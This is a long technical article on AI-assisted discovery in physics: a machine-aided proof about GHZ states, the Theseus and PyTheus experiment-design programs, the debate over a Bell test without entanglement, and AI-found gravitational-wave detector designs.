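The conjecture is now proved, and *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (Krenn, Firsching and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happened. In April 2026 AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with Lean, proved that the number of levels must be smaller than the number of photons. In July Kenta Kitamura tightened this bound with AI assistance. On 26 September Rishi Rajasekaran, using the AI coding tools Codex and Claude, submitted a proof of the whole conjecture, and Lean has verified the proof. *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources* (Li and Liu, 2026) also treats Rajasekaran's proof as settling the conjecture, although Chandran and Gajjala's October paper still calls the problem open.

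Physicists can explain the April proof in terms of an experiment. Suppose pair sources could make a four-photon GHZ state with four levels, and we measure photon 1 in an equal superposition of the levels. Its partner is in one of the three other paths and has an amplitude for each of the four levels, so these amplitudes form a table with three rows and four columns.

If one column contains only zeros, the partner is never in that level, and the other three photons can't all be in it, though a true GHZ state would give that result with a probability of 1/16. If every column has a nonzero entry, the argument relies on there being more columns than rows. A row with only one nonzero entry rules out one level, so three rows can rule out at most three. For a level that remains, one can choose measurements of the three photons that make the partner's amplitude cancel in every row, while a true GHZ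 state could still produce the result. In both cases the state from the pair sources behaves differently from a GHZ state, so pair sources can't have made one.

According to Krenn and colleagues, nobody has yet understood Rajasekaran's proof or translated it into quantum optics. Physicists therefore know that the exact six-photon, three-level state is impossible with these sources, but they have no physical explanation for this case.

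The limit applies only to sources that emit pairs. Li and Liu prove that sources of three photons can produce GHZ states with any number of levels. Six paths, for example, contain 20 possible triplets, and only one other triplet covers the three paths that each leaves out. The triplets therefore form ten separate matchings, so giving each matching its own colour produces ten levels without any mixed matching.

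### How Theseus searches

MELVIN represented its designs as sequences of components. In 2020 Krenn and three colleagues presented Theseus, a program that searches over graphs instead. The graph notation had covered only post-selected experiments, so they extended it to operations on incoming photons and to experiments in which trigger detectors signal that a state has been produced.

As *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* explains, the search starts from a complete graph, which contains every possible edge. Two paths can share an edge for each combination of two levels, so n paths and d levels give d² × n(n − 1)/2 edges. That is 24 edges for four photons with two levels and 135 for six photons with three. The program gives every edge an adjustable weight and minimises a loss, a score for which lower is better:

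L = (1 − F) + α × (sum of the sizes of all weights)

The first part falls as the fidelity F rises. The second part penalises large weights, and people choose the number α that sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty also favours designs with few edges. In a four-photon experiment, |0000⟩ can get an amplitude of 1 from a single matching whose two edges have weight 1. All three matchings together can also give this amplitude if each of their six edges has weight 1/√3, or about 0.58. The weights add up to 2 in the first case and 3.46 in the second, so minimising the penalty favours the single matching. A penalty on the squares of the weights would be the same for both designs.

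Theseus minimises the loss with a form of gradient descent that also estimates how quickly the slopes change. If the fidelity exceeds 0.95 and the weights are small enough, the program deletes an edge and optimises the smaller graph. It can pick the edge at random, favour edges with small weights or always pick the edge with the smallest weight. If the smaller graph doesn't meet both conditions, the program tries again from different starting weights, up to a fixed number of times. The search ends when the program can no longer find a solution after a deletion.

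### Speed and results

The researchers first tested Theseus on finding three-photon states with different kinds of entanglement, a task that MELVIN had already attempted. Of 81 known possibilities, MELVIN had found 51 in 150 processor-hours. Theseus found 51 in less than 15 minutes, about 600 times as fast, and reached 76 within two hours. A program that learned from rewards had found 17, which Theseus matched in two seconds.

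Theseus's speed advantage was much larger for a controlled-NOT gate, in which the level of one photon determines whether the level of another changes. An earlier search had needed 150,000 processor-hours to find a version for photons with more than two levels. Theseus found a simpler one in about a second. Dividing the two times gives a speedup of more than 500 million, which the researchers round down to 100 million.

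Some of this gain comes from the change of notation. MELVIN had to assemble beam splitters and holograms into a working sequence, whereas Theseus adjusts the weights of an abstract graph, which someone must then translate into components. Some computing problems remain. The number of possible matchings grows from 945 for ten paths to 10,395 for 12, and nobody knows an efficient way to count the matchings in a large graph.

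Theseus also produced designs for problems that were still open. One is a way to approximate the six-photon, three-level GHZ state. In the nine-crystal example above, the unwanted matching consists of one edge from each level: e–f, a–c and b–d. Give these three edges a smaller weight ω and leave the others at 1. Each wanted matching contains one weakened edge and has weight ω, while the unwanted matching contains all three and has weight ω³. The fidelity becomes

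F = 3/(3 + ω⁴)

At ω = 1 the fidelity is 0.75, as before. At ω = 0.5 it rises to 0.98, but the rate of six-photon events falls to about 19 per cent of its original value. At ω = 0.3 the fidelity is 0.997 and the rate is about 7 per cent of the original.

Weakening the edges that occur in unwanted matchings also works for more photons and more levels. Krenn and his colleagues could generalise the method this way without running the program again. Their claim that the design gets around the proof that such states are impossible is too strong. The proof concerns exact states, and here the fidelity reaches 1 only when ω is zero and no six-photon events remain. But the design does show experimenters how to increase fidelity by accepting a lower production rate.

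### An idea read from a pruned graph

The clearest example of a new concept comes from heralded entanglement. In a heralded experiment, a particular pattern of clicks in the trigger detectors signals that an entangled state is leaving the setup. Post-selection requires detecting the entangled photons themselves, so an experimenter can't confirm that the state exists before using it. The researchers wanted to herald two photons in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩ + |22⟩)/√3.

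The final design has two output paths, a and b, and six trigger paths, c to h. A successful run requires eight photons, or four pairs. However, three pairs are enough to set off all six triggers, and the detectors then signal that a state was produced even though the output paths are empty. These false signals can easily outnumber the real ones because they require one fewer pair.

Suppose each pair has an amplitude of 0.1, so that it appears with a probability of one in 100. If we ignore the number of ways each event can happen, three particular pairs appear together with an amplitude of 0.1³ and a probability of one in a million. Four pairs have an amplitude of 0.1⁴ and a probability of one in 100 million, so there would be about 100 false announcements for each real one.

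The pruned graph contained two ways to set off the triggers with empty outputs, with weights of equal size but opposite sign. In the example above, the amplitudes would be 0.001 and −0.001, which add to zero, so these false announcements would never occur. The same signs make the matchings for |00⟩, |11⟩ and |22⟩ reinforce one another and those for unwanted combinations such as |12⟩ cancel.

The researchers say nobody had explored cancelling an empty output in this way before. They extended the idea, without further calculation, to pairs of photons with any number of levels. For the three-level version, they estimated that a standard pulsed laser would produce about ten announced states per second, at a fidelity high enough to confirm three-level entanglement.

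A design for heralding a three-photon, two-level GHZ state uses the same principle. It has seven triggers and needs ten photons. Eight photons can set off all the triggers and leave a single photon in the outputs, so the design gives each of these events two ways to happen, and the two ways cancel. The design needs fewer resources than proposals from about a decade earlier that nobody had built.

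For the ordinary two-level controlled-NOT gate, however, Theseus's solution used the same principle as an experiment published 16 years earlier. The program gave the researchers a new way to interpret a known method.

### Does a smaller graph give understanding?

The researchers attribute much of their success in interpreting solutions to pruning, which reduces a solution to its "conceptual cores". Scientific American reports that they could understand Theseus's designs almost immediately, unlike MELVIN's. The physicist Renato Renner of ETH Zurich, who reviewed the Theseus paper, thought a graph with as few connections as possible was easier to understand than a very complex one.

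This evidence supports Theseus as a whole better than it supports pruning in particular. The researchers introduced a new notation, a much faster search and the deletion of edges at the same time. They didn't ask one group of physicists to interpret pruned graphs and another to interpret unpruned ones. The people who found the designs easy to read had also helped invent the notation.

Graphs were useful even without automatic pruning. They had already exposed the error in the group's five-level proposal and made Bogdanov's argument possible. Hochrainer and colleagues describe how physicists used them to work out by hand a general recipe for W states, another family of entangled states. The notation may therefore account for much of the improvement in readability. Pruning surely helps too, since nobody could take in a graph of 135 overlapping edges at once.

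Theseus's designers chose to favor graphs with few edges, which physics does not require. They added a penalty for edges to the loss and programmed Theseus to delete edges whenever it could. The result also depends on the fidelity threshold they chose. If an edge raises the fidelity from 0.96 to 0.99, Theseus may delete it, because 0.96 still meets the threshold. The remaining graph can then explain the main effect but omit a correction that an experimenter would want.

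The procedure also doesn't guarantee the smallest graph. It removes one edge at a time, and an early deletion can rule out a smaller solution. A failed attempt after a deletion doesn't prove the edge was necessary, because other starting weights might have worked.

Counting edges is also a poor way to estimate how hard an experiment is to build. The same graph can be built, for example, with ordinary components on an optical table, on a photonic chip, or with crystals whose output paths overlap. When edges with different colours meet at a vertex, experimenters can often combine the photons' paths without losing photons, for instance by using polarisation. When the colours are the same, they need either a beam splitter, which sends some photons the wrong way, or path identity, which requires precise alignment. A graph with more edges could therefore be easier to build, but the loss function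 has no term for this.

A larger graph is sometimes easier to explain than a smaller one. A complete graph on six vertices has 15 edges, but a person can describe it in one sentence: every path shares a source with every other path. An irregular graph with ten edges might need every edge listed. Deleting edges can destroy the symmetry and repeated patterns that often make a rule easier to see. The pruned graph for the heralded pair was readable partly because it kept two routes to an empty output instead of one. The second route was kept because removing it would have lowered the fidelity, and the researchers understood its purpose only when they worked out which false announcements it cancelled.

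## A new way to entangle independent photons: doubted, built and debated

Krenn's group later wrote a successor to Theseus, and one of the new program's designs looked so odd that Krenn didn't believe it. The design was for entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted.

### The standard procedure

Physicists long assumed that particles had to start out in the same place to become entangled. In 1993 Żukowski, Zeilinger, Horne and Ekert proposed a way to entangle particles that start out apart, and Pan and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1998. The method has since become a building block of quantum communication networks.

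The procedure starts with two sources that each emit a pair of photons in the entangled state (|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2, where H and V stand for horizontal and vertical polarisation. Photons 1 and 2 form one pair, and photons 3 and 4 the other. Photon 1 goes to an experimenter called Alice and photon 4 to another called Bob, while photons 2 and 3 go to a station between them. With the photons written in the order 1 to 4, the joint state is

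½(|HHHH⟩ + |HHVV⟩ + |VVHH⟩ + |VVVV⟩)

If the station measured the polarisation of each middle photon and found both horizontal, only the first term would remain. Photons 1 and 4 would then both be horizontal and not entangled.

The station therefore makes a Bell-state measurement, which tests whether photons 2 and 3 are in a particular entangled state without revealing the polarisation of either. If the result is (|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2, which happens a quarter of the time, the first and last terms both remain, and photons 1 and 4 are left in the same state. In practice, the station mixes photons 2 and 3 at a beam splitter, which erases the information about where each came from.

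### The design that Krenn thought was wrong

The new program, PyTheus, takes its name from the programming language Python and from Theseus. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues presented it in the 2023 paper *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus*. Like Theseus, it starts from a very general graph and adjusts it to produce a chosen state.

Krenn's student Sören Arlt used this approach to look for the best way to do entanglement swapping. The researchers specified the result, two entangled photons that had never interacted, but not the method. The program returned a setup that looked nothing like the 1993 design. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine.

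The team then analysed the final design mathematically, separately from the search, and confirmed that it would entangle photons with no shared past. The program had found a simpler arrangement by using multiphoton interference, which physicists had studied as a separate subject.

### The setup, path by path

*Entangling independent particles by path identity* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme and the experiment that tested it. The setup has four crystals, P₁ to P₄, each of which occasionally emits a pair of photons, one horizontally polarised and one vertically polarised. The photons in each pair are not entangled in polarisation.

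- Path 1 starts at P₁, goes through a polarisation rotator and then through P₃, and ends at Alice. A photon from P₁ arrives vertical, and one from P₃ arrives horizontal.
- Path 4 does the same for Bob, with P₂ and P₄. A photon from P₂ arrives vertical, and one from P₄ horizontal.
- Path 2 runs from P₂ through P₃ to a detector, and its photon is vertical whichever crystal emitted it.
- Path 3 runs from P₁ through P₄ to another detector, and its photon is also always vertical.

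Drawn as a graph, the setup is a square with edges 1–3, 3–4, 4–2 and 2–1. No edge joins 1 and 4, so no crystal ever emits a pair shared by Alice and Bob. The square has two perfect matchings. If P₁ and P₂ fire, the photons arrive as |VVVV⟩, and if P₃ and P₄ fire, they arrive as |HVVH⟩. Nothing reveals which two crystals fired, so the amplitudes combine. With all four sources equally strong, the selected state is

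(|HH⟩₁₄ + |VV⟩₁₄)|VV⟩₂₃/√2

Photons 1 and 4 are now maximally entangled. The middle photons are vertical in both terms, so two ordinary detectors can measure them separately without destroying the entanglement. The scheme needs neither polarisation-entangled pairs at the start nor a Bell-state measurement.

Path identity replaces both. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of quantum information processing with identical particles, explains that with path identity the information about the source is already unavailable when the particles are created, so there is nothing to erase later. The review adds that pair sources used this way must not emit a fixed number of photons. If P₁ and P₂ emitted a pair every time, the photons would have a definite origin and there would be no superposition.

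P₁ and P₃ can also fire together, which sends one photon to each middle detector but two to Alice and none to Bob. If P₂ and P₄ fire together, Bob gets two and Alice none. With equal sources, these failures are as common as the successes, so when both middle detectors click, Alice and Bob share a pair only half the time. They have to detect their own photons to find out whether they do. Standard swapping could avoid this problem with ideal sources that emit exactly one entangled pair each, but the new scheme would not work with such sources.

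The scheme can even leave photon 3 undetected. In that case, P₂ and P₃ firing together also looks like a success, because it sends two photons to path 2 and one each to Alice and Bob. To make this rare, the experimenters weaken P₂ and P₃, so that the unwanted event requires two weak sources to fire, while each wanted event requires one weak source and one strong one.

### The experiment in Nanjing

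Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University built the setup and reported the results in December 2024. Krenn was a co-author, so this wasn't an independent test of the design.

One crystal served as all four sources. The group split a pulsed violet laser into two beams, sent both through the crystal and reflected them back through it, so that each beam had two chances to create a photon pair. Mirrors returned the photons from the first pass so that they overlapped with any from the second. The group swapped the two middle paths on the way and adjusted the mirrors so that photons from either pass would arrive at the same time.

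The group reconstructed the state of photons 1 and 4 from measurements in several polarisation directions. Its fidelity to the target state was 0.868 ± 0.007, above the maximum of 0.5 for a state without entanglement.

They also tested a Bell inequality, a limit on how strongly distant results can agree if local realism holds. Local realism is the idea that each result depends only on the properties a particle carries and on the setting of the device that measures it. Alice chooses between two settings and Bob between two others, and each records +1 or −1. Suppose that every pair carries fixed results A₁ and A₂ for Alice's settings and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's. Then

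−A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂B₂ = A₁(B₂ − B₁) + A₂(B₁ + B₂)

Since B₁ and B₂ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average over many pairs, called S, therefore can't be larger than 2, as long as the settings don't influence which pairs the experimenters count. Quantum mechanics allows S to reach 2√2, about 2.83. The group measured 2.27 ± 0.08, more than three standard deviations above 2.

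In a second run, they ignored photon 3. The strong sources produced about 33,000 detected pairs per second and the weak ones about 1,000. The fidelity fell to 0.614 ± 0.011, still ten standard deviations above 0.5. By the scheme's formula, the unwanted combination should make up only a few per cent of events at these rates, so most of the drop must have other causes.

The experiment confirmed that the design works. The search had already produced a more general idea. According to Wang and colleagues, the PyTheus paper includes an extension that entangles several pairs at once with fewer particles than the standard method. They suggest that other network protocols might also need fewer resources, but leave practical protocols to future work.

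### A Bell violation without entanglement?

The group made a much bolder claim in its next paper, *Violation of Bell Inequality with Unentangled Photons* (August 2025). Wang, Hou and colleagues, including Zeilinger and Krenn, reported a violation that they attributed to path identity instead of entanglement. The paper credits a 2019 theoretical proposal for the scheme, which didn't come from PyTheus.

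The layout is the same square of four sources, but without the polarisation rotators, so it shows the same kind of four-photon interference as the earlier experiment on a silicon chip. Alice controls a phase α on one of her two paths, and Bob controls a phase β on one of his. The rate at which all four detectors fire together is proportional to

2 + 2cos(α + β)

The number of pairs that Alice or Bob detects alone doesn't change with the phases.

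A Bell test needs two possible results on each side, but this setup has only one, the detection of a pair, which the group called +1. For the missing −1, they shifted the phase by π and counted pairs again. At one combination of settings, they counted 77 four-photon events in a minute. Shifting Bob's phase gave 295, shifting Alice's gave 371, and shifting both gave 58. They treated these as the four possible results of a single measurement and calculated the average product as

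E = (77 − 295 − 371 + 58)/801 = −0.66

The other three combinations gave 0.58, 0.42 and 0.61. Subtracting the first value and adding the others gives S = 2.275 ± 0.057, more than four standard deviations above the limit.

### The critics' argument

Three groups of physicists responded within about five weeks. Wójcik and Wójcik (2025), in *Simple explanation of apparent Bell nonlocality of unentangled photons*, gave the simplest version of the objection. Their example is a source that always emits two horizontal photons, with a brightness proportional to cos²((α + β)/2). Both polarisation measurements always give +1, so the average product is always 1 and S is exactly 2. But calculating the missing results from the brightness at other phases, as the Nanjing group did, gives an S of 2√2. The phases in this example control the source and don't measure anything. Wójcik and Wójcik argue that the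 phases in the real experiment play the same role once the group has selected the four-photon events.

In *Bell Inequality Violations Without Entanglement?*, Wharton and Price (2025) explain why post-selection can create such correlations. In their toy example of what statisticians call collider bias, Alice and Bob each choose a setting and toss a coin, then send their settings and results to Charlie. Charlie can discard runs until Alice's setting matches Bob's coin in all the runs that remain, although neither influenced the other.

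Wharton and Price also simulated the Nanjing layout with classical light waves. Each of the four incoming waves had half the energy of a photon and a random phase, and a run counted only if all four outgoing waves had at least the energy of one photon. The four-way detection rate followed nearly the same curve as in the quantum calculation, and the same method of analysis gave a "violation" of the limit. But of the starting phases that passed the selection at one setting, only about half could pass at any of the four settings used for a different average. So changing the settings changed which runs were counted, which the derivation of the limit doesn't allow.

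One weakness of this simulation is that its curve matches only at a laser gain of 0.25, whereas the experiment's gain was about 0.096. At lower gains, the simulated rate flattens out at zero.

*Unquestionable Bell theorem for interwoven frustrated down conversion processes* (Cieśliński, Larsson and colleagues, 2025) presents a local model that doesn't have this problem. The two stations share a random angle and a random number from the start of each run. Whether a station registers a pair is determined by a fixed rule that uses these two values and the station's own phase, but not the other station's phase. The model exactly reproduces the predicted rates for Alice's pairs, Bob's pairs and the four-photon events at the gain used in the experiment.

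This is possible because four-photon events are rare. At that gain, Alice would register a pair in about 0.9 per cent of pulses even with perfect detectors, but all four photons would appear in at most 0.034 per cent. Bob would therefore register a pair in fewer than 4 per cent of the runs in which Alice did. According to Cieśliński and colleagues, the claimed violation requires assuming, in addition to local realism, that an unobserved −1 result exists, that its rates equal those measured after the phase shift, and that the selected events fairly represent all the others.

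They also dispute the word "unentangled". The four photons that remain after selection are not entangled with one another. But the light that reaches Alice's and Bob's stations from the first two crystals is in a superposition that includes no photons and four photons, roughly

(1 − g²)|0000⟩ − g²|1111⟩

where g is the gain and each digit is the number of photons in a path. This state is entangled. If the light were instead in one of the two states at random, the interference would disappear.

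### The authors' defence

Wang and colleagues anticipated several of these objections in the Nanjing paper. They address the missing result by comparing their method to early Bell tests with polarisers. A polariser set to transmit horizontal light blocks vertical photons, so experimenters rotated it by 90 degrees to count them. Wang and colleagues regard shifting the phase by π as the equivalent step, and they state that they assume the selected events are a fair sample.

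They also considered entanglement with the vacuum, the case in which no photons are present. For a state that combines the vacuum with the four-photon term, they calculated S = 1.467 ± 0.009, well below 2, and concluded that this entanglement was too weak to explain their result. They also rejected the view that the photons are in a superposition of two origins. When the interference is destructive, no four-photon event occurs, so in their opinion there are no photons whose origin could be described.

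They conceded that they relied on post-selection and that Alice's and Bob's settings were too close together to rule out ordinary signals between them. They expected critics to find local models tailored to the experiment, but they also expected better hardware to exclude those models, as it did over decades for Bell tests with entangled particles.

The comparison with polarisers is the weakest part of this defence. Experimenters can replace a polariser with a beam splitter that sends vertical photons to a second detector, and so detect the photons the polariser would have blocked. A polarisation measurement sorts photons that already exist, so turning the polariser doesn't change how many there are. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, shifting the phase changes how many four-photon events the crystals produce. This objection doesn't apply to the S value from 2024, because Alice and Bob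 measured polarisation.

Better hardware wouldn't help either, because Cieśliński and colleagues' model reproduces the predictions for a perfect version of the experiment, and Wharton and Price's simulation assumes perfect detection. The vacuum calculation uses the state after all four crystals, but the critics' point is about the state before the light enters the crystals at Alice's and Bob's stations. On the evidence so far, the critics are right that the experiment didn't violate a Bell inequality.

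### A test that could work

Cieśliński and colleagues also proposed a way to fix the experiment. Alice and Bob would treat the last two crystals as part of their measuring devices, and each would choose a setting by switching on or off the laser light to their own crystal. The four-photon probability is g⁴ if either crystal is off, and zero if both are on and the phases are set for cancellation. No local model can reproduce this combination of probabilities.

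The test uses the Clauser–Horne inequality, a version of Bell's limit that needs only one kind of detection on each side. With perfect detectors, the interference visibility must exceed 0.5, and the 2025 experiment reached about 0.78. Photon losses make the test harder, because Alice's pairs require two detections and the four-photon events require four. If every photon has the same chance of detection, that chance must exceed about 88 per cent at the measured visibility, unless the experimenters again assume that the detected photons are a fair sample.

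*Physical Review Letters* published this analysis in 2026, according to *Did they really break quantum physics?* from ICTQT, the Gdańsk institute where most of the analysis's authors work. In *Multipartite Bell-Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger nonclassicality from interwoven frustrated down-conversion*, Żukowski, Cieśliński and colleagues (2026) call the original claim "premature" and extend the on-off test to any number of observers. Their numerical search for three observers found no violation using the phases alone.

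### Agreeing on the counts but not on their meaning

Both sides of this dispute accept the data and use the same formula for the four-photon rate. Wójcik and Wójcik call the experimental results "unquestionably valid", and the critics in Gdańsk call the experiment that first tested this type of interference "trailblazing". The two sides disagree about whether a phase shift counts as a measurement setting, whether a probability can include a result that no detector registers, and whether a superposition with the vacuum counts as entanglement.

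The critics don't fully agree with one another. Wharton and Price argue that the observed correlations don't require quantum physics, and they take no position on whether the experiment contains hidden entanglement. Cieśliński and colleagues argue that entanglement causes the interference, and that the on-off test would show that the process is truly quantum.

What counts as entanglement also matters for the design PyTheus found. Wang and colleagues present it as proof that independent photons can become entangled without any earlier entanglement. That is true of polarisation, but after the first two crystals, paths 1 and 3 are already in a superposition of no photons and one photon each, and so are paths 2 and 4. By the critics' definition, this is entanglement, and the setup converts it into polarisation entanglement between Alice and Bob. PyTheus could calculate whether a design would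 produce the target state, but whether the design does so without prior entanglement depends on which definition physicists choose.

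## Gravitational-wave detectors: designs that took months to understand

The Nanjing group could test PyTheus's design by building it on an optical table, but a gravitational-wave detector is kilometres long, so physicists need good reasons to trust a new design before building it. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), led the team that optimised the detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the mid-2000s. Quanta Magazine reports that after LIGO's first detection in 2015, he wanted to know whether a better design existed and turned to software that Krenn had first written for quantum optics. Krenn, Adhikari and Yehonathan Drori released their results in December 2023, and *Physical Review X* published them in 2025.

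### How a laser interferometer detects a gravitational wave

A gravitational wave is a ripple in spacetime, produced, for example, when two black holes collide. As it passes, it stretches distances in one direction and shrinks them in the perpendicular direction, then does the reverse. Each LIGO detector has two perpendicular arms, both 4 kilometres long. A beam splitter sends laser light down both arms, and mirrors send it back to the beam splitter, where the two beams meet. Operators adjust the arms so that the beams almost cancel on the side facing the photodetector. A passing wave changes how well they cancel, and so how much light reaches the photodetector.

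Physicists describe the strength of a gravitational wave by its strain, h = ΔL/L, the change in length divided by the length. A strain of 10⁻²¹ changes a 4-kilometre detector arm by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

Extra mirrors make the signal larger. In each arm, two mirrors form a cavity in which light bounces back and forth about 300 times. This makes the arm act as if it were about 1,200 kilometres long, according to *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Adhikari's research group, Caltech Experimental Gravity. Another mirror sends unused light back towards the arms, and a mirror at the output adjusts which frequencies the detector senses best.

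### Noise at low and high frequencies

Shot noise is the main limit at high frequencies. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons typically varies by √N, a relative error of 1/√N. A hundred times as much light makes the relative error ten times smaller. High-frequency waves are also harder to detect because the arm can switch between stretching and shrinking while the light is still inside it, so part of the signal cancels.

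More light causes a different problem at low frequencies. Photons push on the mirrors, and random variations in their number shake the mirrors, an effect called radiation-pressure noise. A force of a given size moves a free mirror by an amount proportional to 1/f², where f is the frequency, so the mirror moves 100 times as far at 10 hertz as at 100 hertz.

In a simple model, the total noise power for laser power P is

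a/P + bP/f⁴

The first term is shot noise, the second is radiation-pressure noise, and a and b are constants. At a given frequency f, the sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at laser power P = f²√(a/b) and gives a total of 2√(ab)/f². This minimum is called the standard quantum limit, and it is lower for heavier mirrors and longer arms.

Both kinds of quantum noise come from small fluctuations of the electromagnetic field, which exist even in empty space and enter the interferometer through its output. Fluctuations in phase produce shot noise, while fluctuations in amplitude push the mirrors. Experimenters can send in squeezed light, which has smaller fluctuations in one of these properties and larger ones in the other. Since 2023, LIGO has used a 300-metre filter cavity to squeeze different properties at different frequencies.

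Ordinary noise also affects low frequencies. The ground shakes, and heat makes the mirrors' coatings and suspensions vibrate. Caltech Experimental Gravity estimates that suspension, ground and local gravity noise dominate below about 30 hertz.

### What the physicists specified

The physicists first gave the program very few limits, so it could propose detectors hundreds of kilometres long with thousands of elements. The published search was much more restricted.

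Its search space was a single general interferometer, which Krenn and colleagues call a quasi-universal interferometer (UIFO). The UIFO is a square grid of cells, each with four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a device that routes light according to its direction of travel. Lasers or sources of squeezed light feed three sides of the grid, and the detector is on the fourth. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable parameters, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463.

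Adjusting these numbers can change the layout. A mirror that transmits all light has no effect, and one that reflects nearly all of it blocks a path. The program can therefore use gradient descent to reduce the grid to a particular layout, much as Theseus did with a complete graph.

The physicists set four targets. One was a general-purpose detector for 20 to 5,000 hertz. The others were detectors for black holes left by the earliest stars (10 to 30 hertz), supernovae (200 to 1,000 hertz), and the collision of two neutron stars and its aftermath (800 to 3,000 hertz).

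The objective function averaged the logarithm of the noise, expressed as strain, over 100 frequencies in the chosen band. Because of the logarithm, halving the noise at any frequency improved the score by the same amount. With fewer frequencies, the program produced designs with very narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies being scored, which would score well but be nearly useless as detectors.

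The main constraints came from the plans for LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade with cooled silicon mirrors:

- no optical path longer than 4 kilometres;
- suspended mirrors of between 10 grams and 200 kilograms;
- a loss of at least 5 parts per million at each optical element;
- at most 3.5 megawatts of light reflected from an element and 2 kilowatts passing through it;
- squeezing of at most 10 decibels, which means reducing the noise power to a tenth.

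Voyager was also the baseline for comparison. Krenn and colleagues described it with more than 50 variables and optimised these for each band. They reasoned that if a new design still performed better, its layout must be better, not just its settings. That follows only if the optimisation found Voyager's best settings, which a gradient method can't guarantee, but the comparison is much fairer than one with Voyager at its published settings.

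### How many designs won, and by how much

The search program, Urania, keeps a pool of thousands of designs. It runs about 1,000 optimisations in parallel, choosing better designs more often as starting points. It slightly disturbs these designs so that the optimisations don't get stuck. A second process removes parts that have no effect and returns the simpler designs to the pool. The scores improved in jumps, with long flat periods between them. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

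Krenn and colleagues usually say there are 50 winning designs, but their counts for the four bands add up to 59, and their chart of the collection also shows 59.

| Target | Band (Hz) | Winning designs | Largest gain over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Earliest black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
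| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The gain depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In the lowest band, it falls from 9.5 to 2.2 when Voyager's settings are tuned for that band. These figures are the largest gains. Averaged across its band, the best supernova design is only 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager.

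Astronomers care about these factors because a detector that is twice as sensitive can detect the same source twice as far away, in a volume of space eight times as large. An average gain of 4.1 for neutron-star mergers would therefore raise the expected number of detections by a factor of about 69. In a later abstract, Krenn and colleagues report a gain in volume of up to 50 times, as does Caltech Experimental Gravity. Because volume grows with the cube of sensitivity, a modest correction to the sensitivity can account for the difference between 69 and 50.

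The designs are public, in a collection called the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. They differ in complexity, detector placement, path-length limits and whether the calculation includes thermal and ground noise. Two-thirds are for neutron-star mergers, so the total number of designs isn't evidence that Voyager is equally easy to beat everywhere.

Adhikari gave a far smaller figure in an interview with Quanta Magazine. He said that with the program's insights available during construction, "we would have had something like 10 or 15% better LIGO sensitivity all along". The figure doesn't appear in the 2023 paper, which compares complete new designs with Voyager in chosen bands. Adhikari was estimating how much the ideas could have improved LIGO as built. By the same cube rule, his 10 to 15 per cent would mean 33 to 52 per cent more detections.

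### Cleaning up the designs

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". They had no symmetry, and he called them a mess. He said that if students had brought him such a design, he would have told them it was ridiculous.

The team simplified the designs to make them readable. For each mirror or beam splitter, they set the transmission to its maximum or minimum and checked the sensitivity. If the sensitivity hardly changed, they kept the new setting, which in effect removed the element or closed a path. This step usually eliminated most of the lasers and squeezed-light sources. The physicists then removed paths that carried almost no signal and replaced them with lasers that supplied the same steady light. Sometimes a short cavity only shifted the phase, which a single mirror could have done. After these changes, they optimised the remaining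 settings again.

The great majority of the designs they examined still had an unusual way of lighting the arms. LIGO uses one laser and a central beam splitter. In the new layout, two lasers light the arms from the side, through the arms' highly reflective mirrors, and a beam splitter at the corner of the L sends light out in two directions. If the lasers are exactly out of phase, their steady light has amplitudes of c and −c in the two outputs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same amplitude, s, in both. A mirror across one output sends its light back to combine with the light in the other. The steady light cancels, c − c = 0, while the signals add to 2s.

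The general-purpose design has one fewer distance for operators to control than Voyager and needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The two lasers would have to be synchronized extremely precisely, though splitting the beam from a single laser near the corner could avoid this.

This layout responds to a gravitational wave in the same way as LIGO's, and it has human precedents. Krenn and colleagues compare it with a scheme by the LIGO pioneer Ronald Drever and with a proposal for observing neutron-star mergers, *Gravitational-Wave Detector for Postmerger Neutron Stars* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Caltech Experimental Gravity's statement that the best designs contain "entirely new physics ideas" is therefore too broad, at least for the feature most of them share.

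### The ring and the older theory

Adhikari's team needed months to understand how one of the designs worked. According to Quanta Magazine, the program had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector, where light circulates before leaving. The team concluded that the design probably used principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier for reducing quantum noise.

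The interview doesn't name the design or the theory. The closest match in the paper is the general-purpose design, in which the signal passes through a 3-kilometre filter cavity on its way to the detector. Krenn and colleagues compare its operation to variational readout, a method described in a 2001 paper by Kimble, Levin, Matsko, Thorne and Vyatchanin. Vyatchanin and Matsko had developed the idea in Moscow in the 1990s.

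Variational readout works because radiation-pressure noise leaves a trace in the light that caused it. Call the incoming amplitude fluctuation X and the phase fluctuation Y. The amplitude fluctuation pushes the mirror, the mirror moves, and its movement shifts the phase of the reflected light. The outgoing light then has

amplitude: X

phase: Y − K·X + s

where s is the signal and K describes how strongly the light moves the mirror. A detector that measures only the phase picks up K·X as noise. But the same X is still present in the amplitude, so a detector can measure a mixture of the two:

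(Y − K·X + s) + K·X = Y + s

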